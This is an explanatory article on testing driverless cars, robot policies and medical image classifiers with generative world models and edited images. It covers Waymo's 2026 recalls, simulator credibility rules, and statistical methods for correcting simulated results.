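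In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model for testing its driverless taxis. Two months later one of the taxis drove into a flood, and by the end of November the company had issued four recalls and stopped driving on freeways. These failures are public, but people outside Waymo can draw only limited conclusions about its simulator because the company's simulated tests are not.

### Generating what the sensors would record

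The Waymo World Model gives the driving software under test generated camera images and lidar readings, which are distances measured with laser pulses. The software decides how to steer and brake, and the model then generates what the car's sensors would record after that action.

Waymo built the model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Most driving simulators, Waymo says, are trained only on their developer's own road recordings, whereas Genie 3's broader training lets this one depict things the fleet has never encountered. The clips in the announcement include a tornado, an elephant, a tropical street under snow, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Ordinary videos contain no lidar readings, so Waymo trained the model further to produce them.

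Engineers can control a simulation in three ways.

| Control | What the engineer specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Driving actions | The path of Waymo's own car | Going ahead where the car originally gave way |
| Scene layout | Roads, traffic signals and other road users | A vehicle placed at a chosen spot |
| Language | Weather, time of day or a whole scene | The same street in fog |

Driving-action control addresses a weakness of older simulators, which rebuild a scene from recorded images. If the simulated car strays too far from the original route, the picture breaks down because no camera recorded the scene from that viewpoint. A generative model fills in the missing parts with plausible detail, but this may not match what was really there. For example, if a parked van hid part of the pavement in the recording, the model has to generate what was behind it.

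All three controls are forms of conditioning, so estimating a crash rate would again require counts of how often each condition occurs on real roads and a realistic mix of scenes within each condition. That realism is hard to verify here. A request for a flooded street does not specify the water's depth, so the depth depends on the model's training videos, and people probably film deep floods more often than puddles.

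Scoring such a scene is also difficult. When an engineer places a lorry in the road through scene layout, its position is recorded, and a program can check whether the car touched it. A scene generated from a sentence has no such record, so somebody has to decide from the generated images whether the water was too deep to cross, and therefore whether the car was right to stop.

### What Waymo has published about accuracy

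Waymo calls the output highly realistic, but its announcement contains many clips and no accuracy figures. It includes no data on how closely the generated lidar matches real lidar, how often a scene contains what the engineer asked for, or how the driving software's behaviour in a generated scene compares with its behaviour on the same real road. Waymo says its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds, but does not say what share used this model or name any decision that depended on it.

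Waymo could easily run some of these checks. Its model can convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar. Waymo considers this the model's most realistic mode because it starts from actual footage, but the model still infers the lidar data. Waymo's cars record camera and lidar data at the same time, so engineers could give the model only the camera images from a real drive and compare the lidar it generates with the car's actual readings.

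Safety testing needs more than convincing video, because a sequence can look right while the world it depicts is inconsistent. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video world models, distinguishes between coherent images and a consistent underlying world. For example, if a pedestrian walks behind a van and never comes out, every frame may be realistic, but the car has passed a test in which the hazard disappeared.

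*GigaWorld-1*, a study of world models for evaluating robots, found that consistency over long sequences and accurate response to the robot's actions mattered more than short-term visual realism. If the same holds for cars, a few seconds of realistic video are weak evidence that a simulator is useful for testing. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concluded in a policy brief that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to judge a world model in safety-critical use.

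### Wayve's altered drives

Wayve, a British developer of driving software, launched a world model called GAIA-3 in December 2025. Its predecessor, which Wayve described in *GAIA-2* (2025), generates video from several camera views at once and depicts roads in Britain, the United States and Germany. Engineers control it by specifying the car's motion, the other road users, the surroundings and the features of the road. GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and EVMagz reports that Wayve trained it on about ten times as much data.

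The earlier model could already generate rare scenes. According to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025), Wayve built GAIA-3 specifically to evaluate driving software. Engineers start from a recorded drive and change part of it, for example by moving the car onto a path that leads towards a collision. They can also change the visual conditions to see whether the software still behaves sensibly, or test how it performs on a different vehicle.

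Starting from a recorded drive has two advantages. The road, traffic and weather really occurred together, so the engineer has to justify only the change. The engineer can also have the model reproduce the drive unchanged and compare the result with the recording frame by frame. However, no recording exists for the altered part, which makes the scenario dangerous. If the car under test brakes hard and the driver behind keeps to the recorded path, the simulation may show a collision that a real driver would have avoided.

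Wayve has said slightly more about validation than Waymo did in its announcement. It has compared GAIA-3 with real driving in internal tests, according to EVMagz, and is working with the University of Warwick on how such models could be used in formal safety evaluation. Internal agreement is encouraging, but outsiders need to know which situations Wayve compared, because a simulator could closely match real driving in ordinary traffic and still simulate a skid incorrectly.

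### Floods and closed lanes

In the United States, a recall is a formal remedy for a safety defect, and for a driverless car it is often a software update. The table lists the main failures that led to Waymo's recalls over floods and closed freeway lanes.

| Date in 2026 | Failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into freeway roadworks in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Temporary freeway restrictions |
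| 20 April | One car enters a flooded road in San Antonio | Recall of 3,791 vehicles |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter freeway roadworks in the San Francisco Bay Area | More freeway restrictions, then a recall of 3,871 vehicles in June |
| 20 May | One car gets stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta | Service paused in the city |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven entries into closed freeway lanes | California ban, national pause and a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

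The San Antonio car was driving empty on a road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Waymo told regulators in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross and had continued at reduced speed. The flood swept the car into a creek, as Claims Journal (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt.

Waymo changed its operating rules the same day to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This changed the deployment distribution, p(x), but not how the car responds to a flood. Such a change can reduce the failure probability quickly, but only to the extent that Waymo can predict floods. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the federal road safety agency's acknowledgement of the recall, lists the permanent remedy as still under development.

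The prediction failed in Atlanta a month later. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the storm had flooded the road before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory. A passenger told the newspaper that her taxi got stuck in a flooded car park and, after a company agent reversed it out, drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods unrelated to the weather, such as those from a burst water main, which no forecast would predict.

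The roadworks failures had several causes. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise signs closing the ramps. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to failing to recognise the roadworks, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. From 16 June, the company installed software that recognised roadworks better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be driving through them. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June.

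The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered the same active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". A department spokesman told KQED that the new incidents had occurred after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

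Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The company's November recall documents list eleven closed-lane incidents, as reported by Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo still had no permanent remedy when Rivers wrote.

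The other November recall concerned police officers and emergency workers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) links it to a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November.

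Federal regulators are also asking whether an earlier remedy worked. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to the company's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 after many more incidents. Most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had installed the remedy.

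### Why familiar failures can survive testing

Any experienced driver could have listed roadworks, floods, school buses and police officers, and Waymo's clips of floods and wrong-way lorries suggest that its engineers were thinking about similar hazards. Yet failures in these kinds of situation remained after all of the company's testing. Waymo had tested its freeway service over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads before opening it to the public in 2025, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*.

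The flood failure suggests that simulating a hazard in one setting is not enough. The simulated cul-de-sac was a residential street, where cars normally travel slowly. The recall concerned faster roads, where the car might slow for deep water but not stop. The car could have responded correctly in a hundred generated cul-de-sacs without exposing this fault. A useful set of tests would also have varied the speed limit, the depth of the water, the traffic behind and how far away the water became visible.

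The San Antonio car had also detected the water. Its error was in how it responded, so better images of floods might not have helped. To find this error, a tester would have to run the driving software in closed-loop simulation and count driving slowly into deep water as a failure. A search that counted only collisions could miss both this error and the freeway incidents, since a car can drive the length of a closed lane without hitting anything.

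These failures could have occurred despite simulation testing for several reasons. Waymo may not have simulated the right version of the situation, or the generated version may have been easier than the real one. The simulation may have exposed the fault, but Waymo may not have judged it serious or frequent enough to delay a release. Or the software may have passed because nobody had defined the behaviour as a failure. Only generating too easy a version would be a fault in the world model, and the public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

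The timing makes it even harder to blame the model. The April recall covers vehicles produced since March 2022, and Waymo's cars were carrying passengers on freeways before the company announced the model. The autumn incidents are more informative because by then Waymo had records of 13 earlier entries into freeway roadworks. Its engineers knew what kind of scene to test, and the simulator lets users control the road layout and other road users. The June software was still not good enough, but Waymo has not said whether it tested that software in generated roadworks.

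The incidents also do not prove that the June update achieved nothing. Comparing the April and May failures with the autumn failures would require the number of closed lanes that Waymo's cars approached in each period, which the company has not released. If the cars approached ten times as many in the autumn, eleven failures would be a large improvement.

The counts also exaggerate how many separate situations caused trouble. All the cars run similar software, so if one mishandles a layout, the next probably will too. Three of the autumn entries were into the same closure on the same day, and the 13 spring entries happened on only three dates. Treating each entry as independent in a statistical test would make any estimated rate look more precise than it is. This repetition helps testers, though, because simulating one troublesome closure could have revealed a fault that several cars later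 repeated.

Recalls are also subject to a selection effect, because they reveal only faults that got through testing. The public never hears about the faults that simulation caught before release. If simulated tests found 99 of every 100 dangerous faults, the recall record would contain only the remaining one, and would look the same as that of a company with fewer faults and a much worse simulator.

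Waymo could use the failures to test its simulator. Its engineers know how the April software behaved on a flooded 40 mph road, so they could run that version through generated floods on similar roads. If the software stopped every time, the simulator would be missing something that mattered in San Antonio. If it slowed down and carried on, the simulator could have exposed the fault before April if someone had run the right test. Researchers have made such comparisons with robots, running the same control software in the real world and inside a video model. Neither Waymo's announcement nor its recall reports describe a comparison like this.

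### Waymo's reply and its crash record

Waymo said that the recent freeway incidents in California had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with the state to resume service. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had "identified an area of improvement" concerning flooded lanes on faster roads. Waymo also points to its overall record, which is much better than human drivers'.

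Over its 271.3 million driverless miles, Waymo counted 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. It also counted 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened. The reduction in crashes causing any injury varied with the type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
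| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

These figures count crashes regardless of fault. This may explain why rear-end crashes fell least, since a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Waymo adjusts the figures for human drivers to match the parts of each city where its taxis drive, and raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police. It does not raise the rate for serious injuries, which probably makes that comparison less favourable to the company. Outside researchers can check Waymo's counts because they come from federally required crash reports.

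This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, but it has much less bearing on the recalls. The human benchmarks exclude freeways, and a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything does not count as a crash. The empty car in the San Antonio creek does not count as an injury crash either.

None of the eleven autumn incidents involved a collision, but that is only mildly reassuring. By Kalra and Paddock's formula for a clean record, this record is compatible at 95% confidence with a rate of nearly one collision for every four entries, even if the incidents were independent. The real risk may be far lower, but a regulator could reasonably decide not to wait for enough incidents to measure it, especially with construction workers on the road.

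### What European regulators ask of a simulator

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior government approval of the design, and NHTSA acts when defects appear. California will lift its freeway ban when Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions", but in its public statement the department does not specify what evidence would be enough or whether simulation would count.

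European rules are more explicit and will matter to Waymo, whose first planned European cities are London and Munich. EU Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, sets out how manufacturers obtain approval for fully automated driving systems. Its indicative target is one death per ten million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well under half the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Demonstrating that a system meets the target through road driving alone would take about 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death.

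Manufacturers can therefore use simulation as part of their evidence, provided they show that it is credible. The regulation divides credibility into five properties. The right-hand column of the table applies them to generated roadworks.

| Property | What the manufacturer has to establish | Possible evidence for generated roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can represent, and the risks of relying on it | A list of the layouts, lighting and sensor effects it covers |
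| Accuracy | How well it reproduces real data | Generated camera and lidar readings compared with those from a real closure |
| Correctness | Whether its data and algorithms are sound | Checks that cones do not move or vanish between frames |
| Usability | What training and procedures its users need | Rules for writing requests and rejecting faulty scenes |
| Fitness for purpose | Whether it suits the system and the conditions in which it will operate | The driving software passing and failing the same closures in both settings |

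A manufacturer has to document where its data came from and what they cover, examine which inputs affect the results most, and estimate the uncertainty that remains. It must also choose measures for comparing the simulation with physical tests and justify how closely the two must agree. If the simulation has random elements, the manufacturer has to describe how much the results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly. A generative model can meet that last requirement if engineers save the random seed and model version, much as the ACAS X testers replayed encounters from their seeds.

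Accuracy is harder to establish for a model whose main attraction is that it can generate almost anything. Evidence that it reproduces rain accurately doesn't establish that it does the same for floods, and nobody can stage a tornado to compare real sensor readings with simulated ones. Physical comparisons are practical for the situations in Waymo's recalls. A company can put cones across a test track, flood a short stretch of it, or have an actor in uniform direct traffic, then generate the same scenes and check whether the car makes the same decisions. Such tests would support simulated results only for similar scenes, but these are the scenes in which the cars have failed.

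Even with a simulator that met all these requirements, estimating a failure rate would require evidence from real roads of how often each kind of closure occurs.

The United Nations is preparing rules that would apply more widely. Its working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote in June. The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe, and to monitor their vehicles after approval. Under the 1958 agreement governing these regulations, countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of an adopted text, so even if the forum adopted the draft in June, the regulation would not be in force by early December 2026. The United States is not a party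 to the agreement, so the regulation would not bind Waymo's American service.

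## Testing robots inside a video model

Robotics researchers have published several of the comparisons between simulated and real tests that are missing for Waymo's simulator, because a robot arm at a table is much easier to test both ways than a car. The system under test is a policy, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl", and outputs the arm's movements.

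Real trials are slow because someone has to set out the objects, watch the robot and reset the table. *GigaWorld-1* cites 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials of the OpenVLA policy. A physics simulator runs faster, but engineers first have to build a 3D model of every object, and cloth, liquids and people are hard to simulate.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues), which used a video model to test versions of the company's own Gemini Robotics policies. The study compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

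### From a photograph to a scored attempt

The researchers further trained Veo 2, Google's text-to-video diffusion model, on recordings of robots. The adapted model takes the current camera images and a planned sequence of robot poses, and generates the images that should follow. The robot has two arms and four cameras: one overhead, one at the side and one on each wrist. The model generates all four views as tiles of a single picture.

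A test of an altered scene has six steps:

1. The tester takes a photograph of a real scene from the overhead camera.
2. An image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, changes the photograph according to a written request, for example by adding a pink brush.
3. Another adapted version of Veo 2 generates the other three camera views from the edited photograph.
4. The policy receives the four views and an instruction, and outputs its next movements.
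5. The video model generates what the cameras would record during those movements, and the policy responds to the new images.
6. After eight seconds of simulated time, a person watches the video and marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

This is closed-loop simulation, which the tester conditions through the request to the image editor. To test an unaltered scene, the tester skips this step and starts from the robot's own four images.

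The researchers first compared the video model with reality using unaltered scenes. The comparison covered five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The researchers rephrased some instructions, added typos to others and translated some into another language. Eight checkpoints (versions of a policy saved during development) attempted the tasks on real robots and in the video model.

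### Correct rankings and wrong rates

The video model ranked the eight checkpoints accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones. To measure errors in the ranking, the researchers used the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, then

violation(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the model puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

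Suppose three policies succeed in 70%, 60% and 30% of real trials, and the model predicts 35%, 40% and 10%. Only the first two are in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 0.10. Each of them has a largest violation of 0.10 and the third has none, so the MMRV is 0.067, where zero would be a perfect ranking. The score is low even though every prediction is at least 20 points too low, because it uses the predictions only to rank the policies. Pearson's correlation, the study's other measure, also misses this kind of error, and would be exactly 1 for a model that halved every success rate.

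In the real study, predicted success rates were also too low, in both ordinary and edited scenes. One likely reason is that a fault in the video, such as an object that vanishes as the gripper closes on it, makes the policy fail at a task it would otherwise have completed.

Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, set out why a ranking can survive such errors. If J is a policy's real performance and Ĵ is the model's prediction, the error in the predicted gap between policies A and B is

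(J_A − J_B) − (Ĵ_A − Ĵ_B) = (J_A − Ĵ_A) − (J_B − Ĵ_B)

If the model underrates both policies by 30 points, the right-hand side is zero and the predicted gap between them is exactly right. Error damages a ranking only when it differs between policies.

A video model that predicts the wrong success rates can still help a developer choose the better of two checkpoints, as long as it ranks them correctly. Deciding whether a robot is safe enough to sell requires accurate rates. If the real success rate is 70% and the model predicts 40%, the predicted failure rate is twice the real one. Importance weights cannot correct this kind of error.

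### Edited scenes

The researchers made four kinds of change to the scenes: a coloured cloth behind the objects, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They then rebuilt the edited scenes on real tables as closely as they could and tested five checkpoints in both settings.

For the checkpoint that had done best in ordinary scenes, the video model predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. The real trials showed the same order, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates and an MMRV of 0.06. This is encouraging but covers only one policy and four kinds of change. Four pairs of unrelated numbers drawn from bell curves will have a correlation of at least 0.86 about 7% of the time.

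The model also predicted which checkpoints would handle each kind of change best, especially with the cloth and the toys. Every checkpoint did so badly with unfamiliar objects that there was little to rank. In the videos, the policy often reached for a familiar object instead, which may explain the poor results. For example, it went for a banana when told to put the pink brush in the bowl.

An earlier method used no video. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) also edited photographs of a robot's surroundings, but then ran an anomaly detector, a program that measures how unusual an image is for a particular policy, and predicted the success rate from its output. (Red teaming means looking for ways to make a system fail.) In more than 500 real trials under twelve altered conditions, the predicted and real success rates differed by just under 19 percentage points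 on average. That error is too large for a safety estimate, but it was small enough to show where the policy needed more training. When the researchers collected new training data under the conditions predicted to be hardest, performance rose to between two and seven times its original level.

### A hand beside the block

Generated scenes are most useful where a real test could hurt someone. Choromanski and colleagues generated pairs of a tabletop image and a request, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, discard every pair that failed any of three conditions:

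- The scene contains a hazard, such as a knife, a hot object or a full glass.
- Nobody could work out the safe action from the image alone or from the request alone.
- Something is ambiguous. The request may mention "the bottle" when there are several and one is unsafe, or name a destination that includes spots too close to an edge. The object may need a particular grip, or a person may be within reach.

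They left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device. A separate filter can refuse those before the robot moves, so there is no need to run the policy on them.

Choromanski and colleagues describe two of the unsafe behaviours they found. When the simulated robot was told to grab a red block quickly, it touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. It also closed a laptop when told to, even though a pair of scissors was lying inside and could have broken the screen. When the researchers then set up both scenes with real props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

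This is convincing as falsification, but two chosen examples don't show how many predicted dangers would be false alarms or how many real dangers the video model would miss. They are even weaker evidence of how often such dangers occur, because the filter kept only hazardous and ambiguous scenes.

The study has other limits. Eight-second videos are too short for many household tasks and for any accident that develops slowly. The model often simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. People scored every video, so testing 10,000 hazardous scenes would require someone to watch a video of each one.

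### Longer episodes and automatic scoring

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) dealt with two of these limits. Its episodes last 30 seconds, and GPT-4o, a language model that can read images, scores them. The opening images came from RoboArena, a public benchmark that collects evaluations of robot policies from many real settings. Eight policies started from those images and acted inside the video model, producing 4,186 videos in about 100 hours on one graphics processor.

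GPT-4o gave each video between 0 and 5 points. A policy that had reached and gripped the right object before the video went wrong kept most of its points, so a fault in the video did not count as a complete failure by the robot. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the policies' scores on the real benchmark. The correlation fell to 0.901 when the researchers counted only complete successes, and to 0.944 when they kept the 0-to-5 scoring but used a different model as judge. Both are still high, but they show that the scoring method matters. Because the points measure progress, the 0.989 is evidence about the policies' relative ability, not their success rates.

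Jeon and colleagues also edited the opening images to show places such as a mine tunnel, a nuclear facility and a spacecraft. The policies' scores in these scenes correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena scores, which the researchers took as a sign that the method could be used for such places. I'm less sure, because nobody ran the robots in a mine, so the comparison can't show whether the model was right about mines. If darkness and dust changed which policy was best, a high correlation with the ordinary scores would mean the model was wrong.

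*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite error, in which the video shows the robot succeeding when it should have failed. This is worse for safety testing because a false success gives testers no reason to look further, while a false failure wastes their time but will be exposed by a real trial. It is also a natural error for these models, because most recordings of robots show successful attempts. Before the researchers corrected for this, their model generated a video of a cup that stayed in mid-air after the gripper let go.

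The researchers gave their model, HF-WM, extra training on altered actions, such as a gripper that opens too early. No recordings of the results existed, so they rewarded the model for videos that followed the altered action and looked physically plausible. They then compared six policies from RoboArena over the same 90 real sessions. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, and the average error was 2.41 percentage points, so HF-WM closely predicted the policies' success rates as well as their ranking.

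However, the policies did not react to the generated video. HF-WM received the first image and the session's full sequence of actions, and predicted the results. This open-loop test is easier than one where the policy reacts to the video, because the recorded actions can reveal what happened. For example, if a robot goes back for a second attempt at a cup, its actions show that the first attempt failed. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that many models look strong in open-loop tests but become much worse once a policy has to act on generated images. A tester who wants to try a new policy in a new scene has no recorded actions to replay.

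### How much depends on the policies compared

A high correlation between predicted and real scores is easy to get if some policies are much better than others. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) used predictions from a public video model, Ctrl-World, for seven RoboArena policies. Six of them had real progress scores between 0.35 and 0.46, and the seventh scored 0.05. Among the six, the correlation between predicted and real progress scores was only 0.05.

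One weak policy can make the correlation high even when the model can't rank the others. Suppose the model's scores for the six better policies have the right average and spread but no relation to their real order, and only its score for the seventh, weak policy is correct. The correlation over all seven is then 0.94.

Two other studies used policies of clearly different ability, but with a physics simulator instead of real robots. *BWM* (2026) reports results for Ctrl-World on five policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares its own model with an adapted version of Wan2.2, a public video model, on eight policies with success rates from 29% to 85%.

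| Video model | Policies | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboWorld | 8 | Real robots | 0.989 |
| HF-WM | 6 | Real robots, with actions replayed | 0.983 |
| Ctrl-World | 5 of different ability | Physics simulator | 0.986 |
| Ctrl-World | 6 of similar ability | Real robots | 0.05 |
| PrimeSim | 8 of different ability | Physics simulator | 0.99 |
| Adapted Wan2.2 | The same 8 | Physics simulator | 0.91 |

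The two Ctrl-World results use different policies, and only one uses real robots. Noise in the real scores may also explain part of the 0.05. Even after 5,106 real evaluations, Badithela and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the best five policies.

The Wan2.2 result shows that a correlation of 0.91 can still lead to the wrong choice of policy. The three best policies succeeded in 79%, 82% and 85% of the physics simulator's trials, but the video model predicted 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, which puts the best policy last of the three. Developers care about such close comparisons because a new version of a policy is usually only slightly better or worse than the previous one.

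Choosing from a larger pool of policies can widen the gap between the chosen policy and the best one available, because the policy with the highest predicted score is often one whose predicted score is too high. In Ariq and Ahmad's experiments with simulated walking, this gap grew from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale as the pool grew from 8 candidates to 32. In a running task, the gap shrank.

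AnyRank uses the video model's predictions only to plan real trials. The predictions help determine which pairs of policies it tries to separate first, but only the real results decide the ranking. Bad predictions can therefore waste trials, but they cannot raise the chance of a wrong ranking above the limit the tester accepted. Good predictions saved few trials. On a towel-folding task where the correlation was 0.89, they reduced real trials from 204 to 195.

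### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

A tester who needs a success rate, and not just a ranking, can measure the simulator's error and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. They used a physics simulator, but the calculation is the same for a video model. In its simplest form it goes as follows:

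1. Draw a small number of situations, n, and a much larger number, N, from the same deployment distribution.
2. Run the policy in simulation on all of them.
3. Run it on a real robot in the n situations, so that each has a real result, Y, and a simulated one, f.
4. Average Y − f over the n pairs. This average, called the rectifier, estimates how far the simulator is off.
5. Add the rectifier to the average simulated result over the other N situations.

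estimate = (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/N) × Σ fⱼ

The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the simulator is, because any error in the second term also appears in the first with the opposite sign. Badithela and colleagues compute a confidence interval with a method that needs only the lowest and highest possible scores. The method is valid for any number of trials and assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

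Suppose a robot succeeds in 70 of 100 real trials, while the simulator shows 60 successes in the same 100 situations. The rectifier is then +10 points. If the robot succeeds in 62% of 10,000 further simulations, the estimated real success rate is 72%. The precision of this estimate depends on how well the simulator matches the outcomes of individual trials. The table compares two simulators with the same totals, using the normal approximation for the margins of error.

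| Outcome of the 100 pairs | Results usually agree | Results are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 59 | 42 |
| Success only on the real robot | 11 | 28 |
| Success only in simulation | 1 | 18 |
| Failure in both | 29 | 12 |
| Estimated success rate | 72% | 72% |
| 95% margin | ±6.6 points | ±13.2 points |

The 100 real trials alone would give 70%, with a margin of ±9.0 points. The first simulator improves the estimate, and matching that precision with real trials alone would take about 187 trials. The second simulator makes the estimate worse than using only the real trials. Using the 10,000 simulations without any correction would give 62% with a margin of about one point, which looks very precise but is probably about ten points too low.

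With enough simulations, the margin depends almost entirely on the variance of the rectifier:

Var(Y − f) = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results and ρ is the correlation between them across situations. This is smaller than σ_Y², the variance of real results alone, only if ρ is greater than σ_f / (2σ_Y). If real and simulated results vary equally, the correlation has to exceed 0.5 before the simulator adds anything.

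The experiments fit this rule. Badithela and colleagues tested one policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, with a wide range of toy kitchen objects. The correlation was 0.72, and with 60 real trials and 700 extra simulations, the method reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by more than 25%. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When the researchers left out one of that policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator did not help.

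The omitted position was hard both in reality and in simulation. As with the weak policy in RoboArena, one easy distinction had produced most of the agreement between the two, and the simulator could not predict the smaller differences that remained. A high correlation across policies, like RoboWorld's 0.989, also does not guarantee the agreement between individual trials that SureSim requires.

The guarantee also requires the simulated situations to come from the same distribution as the real ones. The experiments met this condition only approximately, because the extra simulated objects came from a separate digital library. If those objects were easier to grip than the real ones, the rectifier would not correct for the difference.

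Rare failures are harder to rule out. Suppose the real robot and the simulator both succeed in all 60 paired trials. By the calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for cars, this result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with the robot failing in nearly 5% of situations where the simulator shows a success. Running more simulations does not reduce that figure. To show that these hidden failures happen less than once in 10,000 attempts, the tester would need about 30,000 paired trials with no hidden failures.

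## Edited X-rays for testing medical image classifiers

The robot studies needed realistic success rates or rankings, but a test of a medical image classifier can have the narrower aim of checking whether the classifier reaches its answer for the right reason. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Most X-rays with a drain therefore also show a pneumothorax, and a classifier can score well by detecting the drain. It will then report a collapsed lung in a patient whose lung has recovered but whose drain is still in place.

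Researchers call this shortcut learning. Ordinary test sets hardly reveal it, because they contain the same association as the training data. In CANDID-PTX, a public collection of chest X-rays, only 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax, and the test portion has just 16 such images. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) made another 628 by removing the pneumothorax from real X-rays and leaving the drain in.

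### How RadEdit changes one feature

The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays, conditioned on radiologists' conclusions or lists of abnormalities. An earlier method, LANCE, edits an image using a description of the wanted result. But the diffusion model had learned that chest drains and pneumothoraces occur together, so asking it to remove the pneumothorax could also remove the drain. LANCE also reduced the contrast and erased the markers that distinguish the patient's left side from the right.

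DiffEdit, another earlier method, confines the change to one region, which it finds by comparing the model's predictions for the old and new descriptions. The learned association affected this method too, and the regions often included the drain and missed part of the pneumothorax. Their overlap with regions drawn by experts scored only 18 out of 100. Since nothing outside the region can change, some edits also left a visible border.

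RadEdit uses two masks, which are maps of the image with the value 1 inside a region and 0 outside. The edit mask marks what must change (the pneumothorax), and the keep mask marks what must stay (the drain). The procedure is as follows:

1. Add increasing amounts of noise to the original X-ray. Save each noisy version and the random numbers needed to retrace the steps back to the original.
2. Start from the noisiest version and have the network predict the noise twice, once with the request "No acute cardiopulmonary process" (a radiologist's phrase for a normal chest) and once with no request.
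3. Combine the two predictions, as shown below.
4. Use the result and the saved random numbers to remove some of the noise.
5. Inside the keep mask, overwrite the image with the saved version of the original at the same noise level.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

The combined prediction is

noise = ε₀ + 15 × (edit mask) × (ε₁ − ε₀)

where ε₁ is the prediction with the request and ε₀ the prediction without it. Outside the edit mask the second term is zero, so the request has no direct effect there. The factor of 15 exaggerates the request inside the mask to make sure the disease disappears. Areas in neither mask can still change slightly, which lets the edit blend into its surroundings.

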